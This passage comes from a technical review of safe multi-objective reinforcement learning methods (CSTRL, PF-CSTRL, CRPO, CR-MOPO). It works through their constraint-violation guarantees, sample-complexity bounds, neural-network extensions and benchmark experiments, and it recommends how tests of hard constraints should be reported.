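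OptPess-LP avoids this problem because each policy it selects is within the limit on its own, so it doesn't need a draw. In the running example, CSTRL's agent could also avoid it. At an allowance of 0.1, for instance, it could choose "fast" with probability 0.25 at every step instead of drawing between 0.4 and 0.1 for the whole episode. But with more than one state, finding a single policy that exactly matches the draw requires the true transition probabilities.

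A designer can also use CSTRL to limit the cost at a single step or at every step, which Li and colleagues call stepwise safety. These limits apply to the expected cost, so individual trajectories can exceed them.

### Choosing a point on the safe Pareto frontier

With several rewards, the designer gives CSTRL a preference λᵢ for each reward i. Let Vᵢ(π) be the expected total of reward i and Vᵢ* the highest total that any safe policy can reach. CSTRL looks for the safe policy that minimises

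μ log Σ exp( λᵢ(Vᵢ* + ι − Vᵢ(π)) / μ ),

where ι is a small positive constant and μ controls the smoothing. This is the smooth Tchebycheff scalarization. When μ is close to zero, it is nearly equal to the largest of the weighted shortfalls λᵢ(Vᵢ* + ι − Vᵢ(π)), so the agent improves whichever reward is furthest behind its own best safe value. A larger μ gives the other rewards more influence.

In the survey robot example, the best safe totals are 4.4 for distance and 4.3 for photographs. With equal preferences, the optimal policy chooses "fast" 30% of the time, "slow" 35% and "stop" 35%. Its totals are 3.7 and 3.6, each 0.7 below the best. Raising the preference for distance to 0.7, with μ and ι near zero, changes the totals to about 3.98 and 3.32. No weighted sum could single out either of these policies.

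Li and colleagues prove that if every preference is positive, each minimiser is safe Pareto optimal, and that each safe Pareto optimal policy is a minimiser for some choice of preferences. All minimisers for a given choice have the same total on every reward. The designer can therefore reach every trade-off on the frontier by changing the preferences.

The agent needs the auxiliary policies because the best safe totals Vᵢ* are unknown. After each episode, it compares the auxiliary policies' optimistic totals with the main policy's and gives more weight to the rewards with the largest weighted shortfalls.

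### The guarantees and the price of a thin margin

CSTRL has two main theorems. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy it runs is within every limit, in the sense that includes the draw, and so is the policy it returns. After T episodes, the returned policy's score on the smooth Tchebycheff measure is also close to the best safe score. The largest term in the bound is proportional to

(H²/(c − b)²) × H³ S^1.5 √(A/T),

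apart from logarithmic factors. For a stepwise limit, 1 replaces H² in the first factor.

This first factor grows as the safety margin shrinks. In the running example it is 10²/(3 − 1)² = 25. The table shows what happens when the designer knows only a less cautious safe policy. The last column follows from the bound shrinking like 1/√T, so a factor four times as large requires 16 times as many episodes.

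| Cost of safe policy | Its probability in the first episode | Factor | Episodes for the same bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 11 | 0.2 times |
| 1 | 78% | 25 | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 100 | 16 times |
| 2.5 | 93% | 400 | 256 times |
| 2.9 | 99% | 10,000 | 160,000 times |

Some such price is unavoidable. Stradi and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's total violation grows more slowly than √T, its bound on lost reward must depend on the size of the margin. The square in CSTRL's factor does seem avoidable. The formula for ψ can be rearranged as

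ψ = (1 − ψ)(U − c)/(c − b).

The agent runs the candidate with probability 1 − ψ, and the data from those runs bring U down towards c. The total use of the safe policy then grows with 1/(c − b), which is 0.5 in the example. The published proof uses a larger factor, 25, instead. The main term in the bound for OptPess-LP also grows with 1/(c − b).

The difference affects how soon the theorem's bound on reward becomes informative. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the term above is about 35,000/√T in the running example. The scores of any two policies differ by at most 10, so the bound is trivial for about the first 12.5 million episodes, even though the problem has only one state and two actions. With a factor of 0.5, it would be trivial for only about 5,000 episodes. In either case, the safety guarantee applies from the first episode.

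CSTRL averages the occupancy measures of all the policies it ran and returns the single policy that corresponds to the average. Li and colleagues present this as an advantage over an earlier method without constraints, which returns one of its policies at random. But their formula uses the true occupancy measures, which depend on transition probabilities that the agent can only estimate. A designer could instead draw one of the policies at random for each episode. The expected totals would be the same, but the result would no longer be a single policy, and individual draws could again exceed the limit.

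### Exploring before the preferences are known

CSTRL must relearn from scratch if the designer changes the preferences. A second version, PF-CSTRL, separates exploration from planning. While exploring, the agent ignores the real rewards and earns an artificial one for visiting state-action pairs about which it has little data. It chooses between candidates and the safe policy as CSTRL does. Afterwards, it can compute a policy for any preferences from the stored data, without further interaction.

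Safe exploration leaves some parts of the environment almost unvisited, but the planner doesn't need accurate estimates there because it only has to compare safe policies. The exploring agent seeks out whatever is uncertain and within reach of a safe policy, so little uncertainty remains along the paths of every safe policy.

This flexibility comes with a looser bound, whose main term is H√S times as large as CSTRL's. With 10 steps and 100 states, that factor is 100, so PF-CSTRL needs 10,000 times as many episodes to reach the same bound. If the bounds reflect actual performance, a designer who wants to compare a handful of preferences would do better to run CSTRL once for each.

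### Weaker prior knowledge

If the designer knows a safe policy but not its cost, the agent can measure the cost by running the policy repeatedly. It stops once the estimated margin is at least three times the possible error, then uses a cautious upper estimate of b. With a margin of 2, a million planned episodes and a 5% chance of failure, this takes at most about 3,600 episodes. The agent runs only the safe policy in this phase, so the guarantee of zero violation still holds.

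If the designer knows no safe policy, the agent has to find one, so some violations are unavoidable. Li and colleagues use two opposing learning procedures for this search. One picks policies to reduce a weighted sum of the costs, while the other shifts the weights towards the constraints with the least room to spare. The search ends when the policies have, on average, stayed far enough below every limit. The agent then uses a random choice among these policies as its safe policy and continues with CSTRL.

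The total violation is at most H times the number of episodes in this phase. It does not grow with T, but it can still be large. The phase lasts on the order of (H⁴S²A + nH²)/ρ² episodes, where n is the number of constraints and ρ is the largest margin by which any policy stays below all the limits. In the running example, this gives about 2,200 episodes and a total violation of up to 22,000. With 100 states and 5 actions but the same margin, it gives about 56 million episodes. The new "safe policy" is also safe only on average. It includes policies from the start of the search, some of which may exceed the limits, and the agent may draw one of them again later.

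Earlier work on a single reward follows a similar pattern.

| Method | What the designer must know | Violation during learning |
|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | A strictly safe policy and its cost | None |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | The cost of some strictly safe policy | Constant signed total |
| SV-OPS | Nothing, but a feasible policy must exist | Total of positive parts grows more slowly than T |
| S-OPS | A strictly safe policy and its costs | None |
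| CV-OPS | Nothing, but a strictly safe policy must exist | Constant total of positive parts |

The first two methods come from Liu and colleagues, and the other three from Stradi and colleagues, whose algorithms also work when the rewards change unpredictably from one episode to the next. S-OPS chooses randomly between a candidate policy and the safe policy, as CSTRL does, and CV-OPS finds a safe policy with two competing procedures. CSTRL's main addition is therefore that it handles several rewards. Li and colleagues also cite Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) among recent conservative methods that keep violations at zero or within a bound.

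### Comparison with CR-MOPO

Li and colleagues call CSTRL's zero violation a strictly stronger safety guarantee than that of Gu and colleagues, who bound the expected violation of CR-MOPO by an amount proportional to 1/√T. The guarantee itself is stronger, but CSTRL also requires much more knowledge at the start.

| | CR-MOPO | CSTRL |
|---|---|---|
| Starting knowledge | None | A strictly safe policy and its costs |
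| Policies that must exist | One that meets every limit | One with a margin below every limit |
| Executed policies | No bound on rejected ones | Within the limits, averaged over the draw |
| Returned policy | Slightly over the limits at most, on average | Within the limits |
| Reward guarantee | Close on at least one reward | Close to the best safe score for the chosen preferences |
| Setting of the theorem | Discounted, tabular | Episodes of fixed length, tabular |

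The reward guarantee may be the more important difference for a designer with a particular trade-off in mind. The robot that always stops can satisfy CR-MOPO's measure, but under CSTRL's measure with equal preferences it falls short by 4.4 on distance and scores much worse than the balanced policy.

CSTRL needs much more computation per update than CR-MOPO. Its occupancy measure has an entry for each combination of step, state, action and next state. With 100 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, that is 500,000 entries, compared with 500 policy parameters in tabular CR-MOPO. With two rewards, CSTRL must solve three projection problems of this size after every episode. It must also find the worst plausible transition probabilities for each candidate and each constraint.

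CSTRL can't handle problems where the limit is 0 and no cost can be negative. No policy can then have a cost below the limit, so the factor H²/(c − b)² is infinite, and even the version that searches for a safe policy cannot finish its search. CR-MOPO can still run on these problems, but it accepts policies with a small positive cost.

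## From tables to neural networks

A robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so no table can have a row for every state. Designers instead use a neural network, which calculates the policy from a description of the state. The network uses the same parameters for all states, so an update that changes the policy in one state also changes it in others.

Xu and colleagues prove a separate theorem for CRPO with a simple type of network, but CR-MOPO has no such theorem. In their preprint, Gu and colleagues refer to the appendix for the extension to deep networks, but every proof there covers only the tabular case. The abstract of the 2025 version omits the preprint's phrase "in a tabular setting", although the theorem still applies only to that setting.

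### CRPO's theorem for two-layer networks

The network gives each action a score,

f(s, a) = (1/√M) Σ bᵣ max(0, Wᵣ·ψ(s, a)),

where ψ(s, a) is a list of numbers that describes the state and action, M is the number of hidden units (the width), and the sum runs over these units. The algorithm sets the weights W and b at random and then trains only W. The policy is a softmax of the scores, multiplied by a scale factor that grows by α at every update.

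A second network of the same shape estimates the action values, Q, by temporal-difference learning. The algorithm keeps this network's weights within a fixed distance of their starting values. It then looks for a change in the policy's weights that alters the scores in proportion to the estimated Q. In the tabular setting, the agent can add a multiple of Q to each action's parameter exactly. With neural networks it can only approximate this update, which is one source of extra error.

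Widening the network reduces the error because, in a very wide network, a tiny change in each weight is enough to change the output. Over such small changes, the output is almost linear in the weights, so the network behaves more like a table.

The update as printed can move the weights outside the permitted region after several rectification steps in a row. A reward step keeps them inside because it averages two points in the region, but a rectification step subtracts one of those points. Fitting −Qᵢ and adding the result would probably fix this.

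Xu and colleagues make four assumptions. The first is that the descriptions ψ of the state-action pairs the agent visits are spread out, with few of them close to any one plane through the origin. The second is that the action values of every policy, for the reward and each cost, belong to a class of functions that infinitely wide networks can represent. The third and fourth are that the random errors in the temporal-difference updates and in the cost estimates, respectively, are rarely very large. The theorem still holds without the last two, but requiring a small failure probability then reduces the guaranteed accuracy more.

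The assumption about action values can fail in the Cartpole task that Xu and colleagues used to test CRPO. The agent incurs a cost of 1 as soon as the pole tilts more than 6 degrees, so the action value for that cost jumps at 6 degrees. Functions in the class can't jump there unless ψ does.

### How wide the network must be

Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the theorem bounds both the loss of reward and the excess cost by

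1/((1−γ)√T) + 1/((1−γ)^2.5 M^(1/8)).

More training reduces only the first term. The second shrinks with the width M like 1/M^(1/8), so doubling the width from 64 to 128 reduces the term by only 8%, and halving the term takes 2⁸ = 256 times as many hidden units. The exponent is small because the squared error in policy evaluation shrinks like 1/M^(1/4), and taking the square root halves the exponent.

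If no step costs more than 1, the total cost can be at most 1/(1−γ). The second term falls below that maximum only when M exceeds 1/(1−γ)¹², which is a trillion hidden units at a discount of 0.9. The missing constants could change this figure a great deal, but the theorem is clearly about very wide networks and does not give a useful error bound for ordinary ones.

The first term of the theorem's tolerance, M/((1−γ)√T), has a factor of M that the bound on cost lacks. This is a problem because the algorithm accepts constraint violations up to the tolerance, so the bound should be at least as large. If the factor is correct, halving the total error requires a network 256 times as wide and about 262,000 times as many updates. If it is a misprint, four times as many updates are enough.

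Xu and colleagues also use the theorem to compare CRPO with the primal-dual method of Ding and colleagues. The two methods have the same rate for reward. With function approximation, the primal-dual method's constraint violation shrinks like 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many updates, compared with four times for CRPO. CRPO's advantage lasts only until the error from the network's limited width dominates.

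Xu and colleagues say their experiments support the comparison, but they used networks with two hidden layers, and the theorem applies only to networks with one. The experiments therefore do not test the theorem's bound, though the results may be consistent with it.

### The tasks for CR-MOPO

Gu and colleagues built Safe Multi-Objective MuJoCo, a benchmark that uses the MuJoCo physics simulator. Each task has at least two rewards and one cost.

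| Robot | Rewards | Cost | Limit per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Staying close to a target speed; saving energy | Distance of the head from a target height | 0.1 |
| Hopper | Forward speed; healthy posture | Energy use | 0.03 |
| Humanoid | Forward speed; height | Energy use | 0.9 |
| Swimmer | Forward speed; leftward speed | Energy use | 0.049 |
| Walker | Forward speed; healthy posture | Energy use | 0.03 |
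| Pusher | Object close to the goal; arm close to the object | Energy use | 0.49 |

Energy use is measured as the size of the robot's actions. It is a reward to improve for HalfCheetah and a cost to limit for the other robots. The printed formulas put a minus sign on the energy cost for Hopper, Humanoid, Swimmer and Walker. With that sign, the cost could never exceed a positive limit, so the sign is almost certainly a misprint.

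HalfCheetah also has versions with limits of 0.3 and 0.005, and one version of Hopper splits its rewards into three. Two other tasks, Walker-dm and Humanoid-dm, come from the DeepMind Control Suite and have a limit of 1.5 per step. The preprint's appendix does not define their costs.

Each run lasted 500 epochs of 16,000 steps, or 8 million steps in total, with episodes of 1,000 steps. The discount factor was 0.995 and the hidden layers had 64 units. The preprint does not give the tolerance β, so a reader cannot tell how far above the limit an accepted policy could be. It also omits the number of random seeds, which leaves it unclear whether repeated runs would give similar results.

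### Training without the constraint at first

Gu and colleagues began rectifying the policy only after 40 epochs, or 5 on Humanoid-dm. On most tasks, the agent therefore trained for 640,000 steps, 8% of the run, with no limit on its cost. This conflicts with their description of the algorithm as "ensuring safety during learning".

In the running example, such a delay can greatly increase the total excess cost. With a step size of 0.02, CRPO took four rectification steps from p = 0.5 to its first accepted policy, with a total excess cost of about 5. If the agent first takes 40 reward steps, p rises to 0.998 and the expected cost to almost 10. It then needs 36 rectification steps to reach an acceptable policy. The total excess cost is about 431, more than 80 times as much, although the accepted policies afterwards are the same.

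A delay may help the robot learn to move before the constraint restricts it. On a physical robot, however, the extra violations would occur when the policy is least reliable.

Gu and colleagues conclude that their method can guarantee steady improvement in every reward while ensuring safety. The theorem does not support the claim of steady improvement, because a rectification step ignores the rewards and may lower all of them. Rising learning curves would show that these steps did little damage on these tasks, but would not guarantee steady improvement.

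### The comparison with LP3

The main competing method was LP3, from Huang and colleagues, which learns how much weight to give each reward and cost. The preprint and the published version give the same figures for CR-MOPO on each task but in the opposite order, so their results conflict.

| Task and reward | LP3 | CR-MOPO in the preprint | CR-MOPO as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-dm, movement | about 250 | over 800 | over 600 |
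| Walker-dm, height | about 800 | over 600 | over 800 |
| Humanoid-dm, left | about 400 | at least 400 | about 600 |
| Humanoid-dm, forward | about 300 | about 600 | at least 400 |

In the preprint's figures for Walker-dm, CR-MOPO moves much faster than LP3 but LP3 keeps a better height, so neither method dominates the other. A designer who compared them by a weighted sum of movement and height would prefer CR-MOPO if movement had more than about 27% of the weight. In the published figures, CR-MOPO is better at movement and at least slightly better at height. Gu and colleagues do not explain the change.

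On Humanoid-dm, CR-MOPO does at least as well on both rewards in either version. Its total reward is also much higher on both tasks, so the comparison favours CR-MOPO despite the uncertainty about the labels.

The reason for the advantage is less clear. In the preprint, Gu and colleagues suggest that CR-MOPO may do better because its policies go right up to the limit, and they add that a designer who finds this too risky can choose a lower one. If LP3 stayed further below the limit, part of its lower reward came from keeping a larger safety margin. In the running example, a policy with a cost of 2 has a reward of 3.6, while the best policy at the limit of 3 has 4.4. That gap of 0.8 comes from the difference in caution and would exist even if the same algorithm had produced both policies.

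### The comparison with CRPO and a softer version

Gu and colleagues also compared CR-MOPO and its soft version, CR-MOPO-S, with CRPO on HalfCheetah with a cost limit of 0.005. CRPO handles only one reward, so they gave it a weighted sum of the two rewards. All three methods began to limit cost after 40 epochs. Gu and colleagues report that both versions of CR-MOPO achieved better rewards and safety than CRPO and converged faster.

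CR-MOPO and CRPO both rectify, so this experiment mainly tests how they combine rewards. It supports using conflict-averse steps on this task but does not show whether rectification is better than a multiplier or a barrier.

The result for CR-MOPO-S is more relevant to safety. The 2025 version describes the method more clearly than the preprint. According to Gu and colleagues, CR-MOPO-S keeps the cost as a constraint and also treats it as an extra objective, so it checks the limit separately, which a conflict-averse step alone does not do. It satisfied the constraint better than CR-MOPO and earned more reward.

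This makes sense if most violations happen close to the limit, because CR-MOPO-S continues to minimize the cost after the policy becomes safe. The limit of 0.005 is strict, a twentieth of the main HalfCheetah limit, so a margin below the limit probably matters more there than on easier tasks. We can't tell from a single task how general the benefit is.

### Later comparisons

The 2025 version adds two tasks from OmniSafe, a benchmark also used to test PCRPO. Gu and colleagues compared CR-MOPO with PCPO, which projects each updated policy back towards the safe region, and P3O, which adds a penalty for violations. On HalfCheetah, PCPO did poorly on reward and safety. P3O was safer but still exceeded the safety limit, while CR-MOPO stayed within it. On Humanoid, CR-MOPO again had better reward and safety than both.

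These results are better evidence for rectification than the comparison with CRPO, because the other two methods handle constraints differently. The standard versions of these tasks have one reward and one cost, so CR-MOPO has no conflict between rewards to avoid and becomes very similar to CRPO. The results therefore provide little evidence about multi-objective learning, and they cover only two tasks.

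Li and colleagues, who developed CSTRL, divide earlier work on safe multi-objective learning into two groups. Methods like LP3 treat safety as one or more objectives, which does not guarantee a safe policy because the outcome depends on the preferences. Kim and colleagues and Park and colleagues impose explicit constraints instead. Li and colleagues warn that existing constrained methods may still violate their constraints during learning, citing the published version of CR-MOPO.

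The guarantees for CSTRL and for Kim and colleagues' CoMOGA hold only when the sets of states and actions are finite, so they do not apply to robots with continuous joint angles.

### Which premises the experiments met

The tabular theorem for CR-MOPO bounds both reward and cost. The reward bound depends on the full argument about how each update changes the distance to a feasible policy, but the cost bound requires only a nonempty accepted set, accurate cost estimates, and an output from that set. A designer can check at the end of a run whether the set is empty, so the cost bound can still hold when the policy is a neural network.

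| Premise | In CR-MOPO's experiments | Bound on reward | Bound on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parameter for each state-action pair | A network with 64-unit hidden layers | Lost | Holds if the other premises do |
| Accurate action values | 16,000 steps per epoch, error unknown | Lost unless the error is known | Weaker by the error in the cost estimate |
| Prescribed tolerance | Value not given | Lost if the tolerance is too small | Depends on the tolerance used |
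| Prescribed step size | A limit on the change in the policy | Weaker | Not affected |
| Rectification from the start | After 40 epochs, or 5 | Weaker | Not affected for later policies |
| Output drawn from the accepted set | No draw mentioned | Lost | Lost |
| Limit on total discounted cost | Limit per step | Lost if check and update use different totals | Applies to a different quantity |

#### The policy table

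A small change to the running example shows why the bound on reward needs a complete table. Suppose the agent is in state A or state B with equal probability at every step, whatever it does. "Fast" has a cost of 1 in A and 0 in B, and the rewards are as before. The best feasible table chooses "fast" 60% of the time in A and always in B, for a total cost of 3 and a reward of 8.4. A policy with one shared parameter must use the same probability p of choosing "fast" in both states. Its best feasible choice is p = 0.6, which gives a reward of 6.8, and more training cannot improve on that.

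Rectification can also move such a policy away from the best one. At p = 0.7, the cost is 3.5. A small rectification step lowers p in both states, which is right for A but wrong for B. Overall, the Kullback–Leibler distance to the best table increases, whereas in the tabular proof a small enough step would have to reduce it. A real network is much more flexible than a single parameter, but the tabular theorem does not establish how close the network can get.

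#### Action values and cost estimates

At a discount of 0.995, an average error of e in the estimated action-value tables can add 240,000e to the tolerance required in the proof. On HalfCheetah, a steady cost of 0.1 per step adds up to a discounted total of 20. To keep the added tolerance below 2, or 10% of that total, e would have to be less than 0.00001. The paper does not estimate e for its experiments, so its effect on the tolerance cannot be calculated for them.

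The cost check is easier to assess. An epoch of 16,000 steps has about 16 full episodes. If the agent in the running example averaged the cost of 16 runs, a policy with a true cost of 3.5 would have about a 14% chance of passing a check at 3.2. Averaging more runs per check would reduce this risk for both networks and tables.

#### The tolerance, step size and reward weights

Using the prescribed tolerance would not have helped. With 500 updates, two rewards, B₁ = 1 and a discount of 0.995, the formula gives a tolerance above 28,000, even if there were a single state-action pair and learning started at the best policy. If costs are at most 1 per step, no policy can have a discounted total cost above 200, so the algorithm would never rectify the policy. A designer therefore has to use a smaller tolerance and give up the bound on reward.

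The list of settings suggests that Gu and colleagues used an update like TRPO, with a limit of 0.05 on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between successive policies. The step size then varies between updates. The tabular proof can allow for this if the output draw weights each accepted policy in proportion to its step size. But the limit does not shrink in longer runs, so the error from overshooting remains. In the running example, the largest allowed reward step raises p from 0.3 to about 0.45 and the cost from 3 to about 4.5.

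The 2025 version resolves one mismatch between the algorithm and the proof. Gu and colleagues now define each reward weight as a number, ξᵢ(θᵢ + ψ₂), and apply the matrix to the gradients instead. If the preferences ξᵢ add up to one, the theorem's assumption holds with B₁ = 1 + ψ₂ and B₂ = ψ₂. However, the algorithm's reward step has the same direction as before, so it still differs from the one the proof analyses.

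Avoiding conflicts also weakens the bound on reward, which is proportional to B₁/B₂ = 1 + 1/ψ₂. This ratio is 3 at ψ₂ = 0.5 and 11 at ψ₂ = 0.1. The smaller value avoids more conflicts but requires about 13 times as many updates to reach the same bound.

#### The delayed start and the output policy

The theorem can still apply despite the delay, because learning can start from any policy. A designer can treat the policy after 40 epochs as the starting point and keep only policies accepted after that. The bound on reward is weaker because 460 updates remain instead of 500 and the starting policy may be farther from a good one. Policies run during the delay, like rejected policies, have no bound on their cost.

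The guarantee does not cover the last policy, but the designer can easily correct the choice of output by saving the accepted policies and drawing one at random.

#### The limit per step

A limit on the average cost per step matches a limit on the discounted total only if the cost is steady. Suppose a HalfCheetah policy has a cost of 0.3 per step for the first 200 steps of an episode and 0.05 per step for the remaining 800. The average is 0.1, which is at the limit. But the discounted total is about 42, more than twice the 20 that corresponds to a steady 0.1, because discounting gives the early steps more weight. A designer who cares about average cost needs a theorem for averages, or at least needs to measure both quantities.

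### What a test of hard constraints should report

The weakest claim is that the final policy keeps its expected cost within the limit. To test it, researchers should use new episodes to evaluate the policy they would actually deploy, rather than reuse episodes from the cost check, which the policy may have passed because of a lucky estimate. Estimating the cost in the running example to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 420 episodes. Researchers should also state the tolerance.

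Researchers should show each seed separately, because an average over seeds doesn't show how many runs ended with a safe policy. If five independent runs all do, the true failure rate could be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. With ten successful runs, the upper bound is 26%, and it takes 59 to bring it down to 5%.

To support a claim about safety during learning, researchers need to report the cost of every policy executed from the first update onward, including any period without rectification. The most informative summary is the sum of the positive violations, together with the largest violation. If the constraint must hold on every trajectory, researchers should also report how many episodes exceeded the limit and by how much.

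Comparisons between methods should match their actual costs. Researchers could run each method with several cost limits and plot its reward against its actual cost. This would show whether CR-MOPO earns more reward than LP3 at the same level of safety or only stays closer to the limit.

To test rectification itself, the experiments would also have to keep the network, the reward step and the amount of data the same, and change only the response to a violation. The comparison with CRPO changes the reward step instead, and the comparison with LP3 changes both the reward step and the response to a violation.
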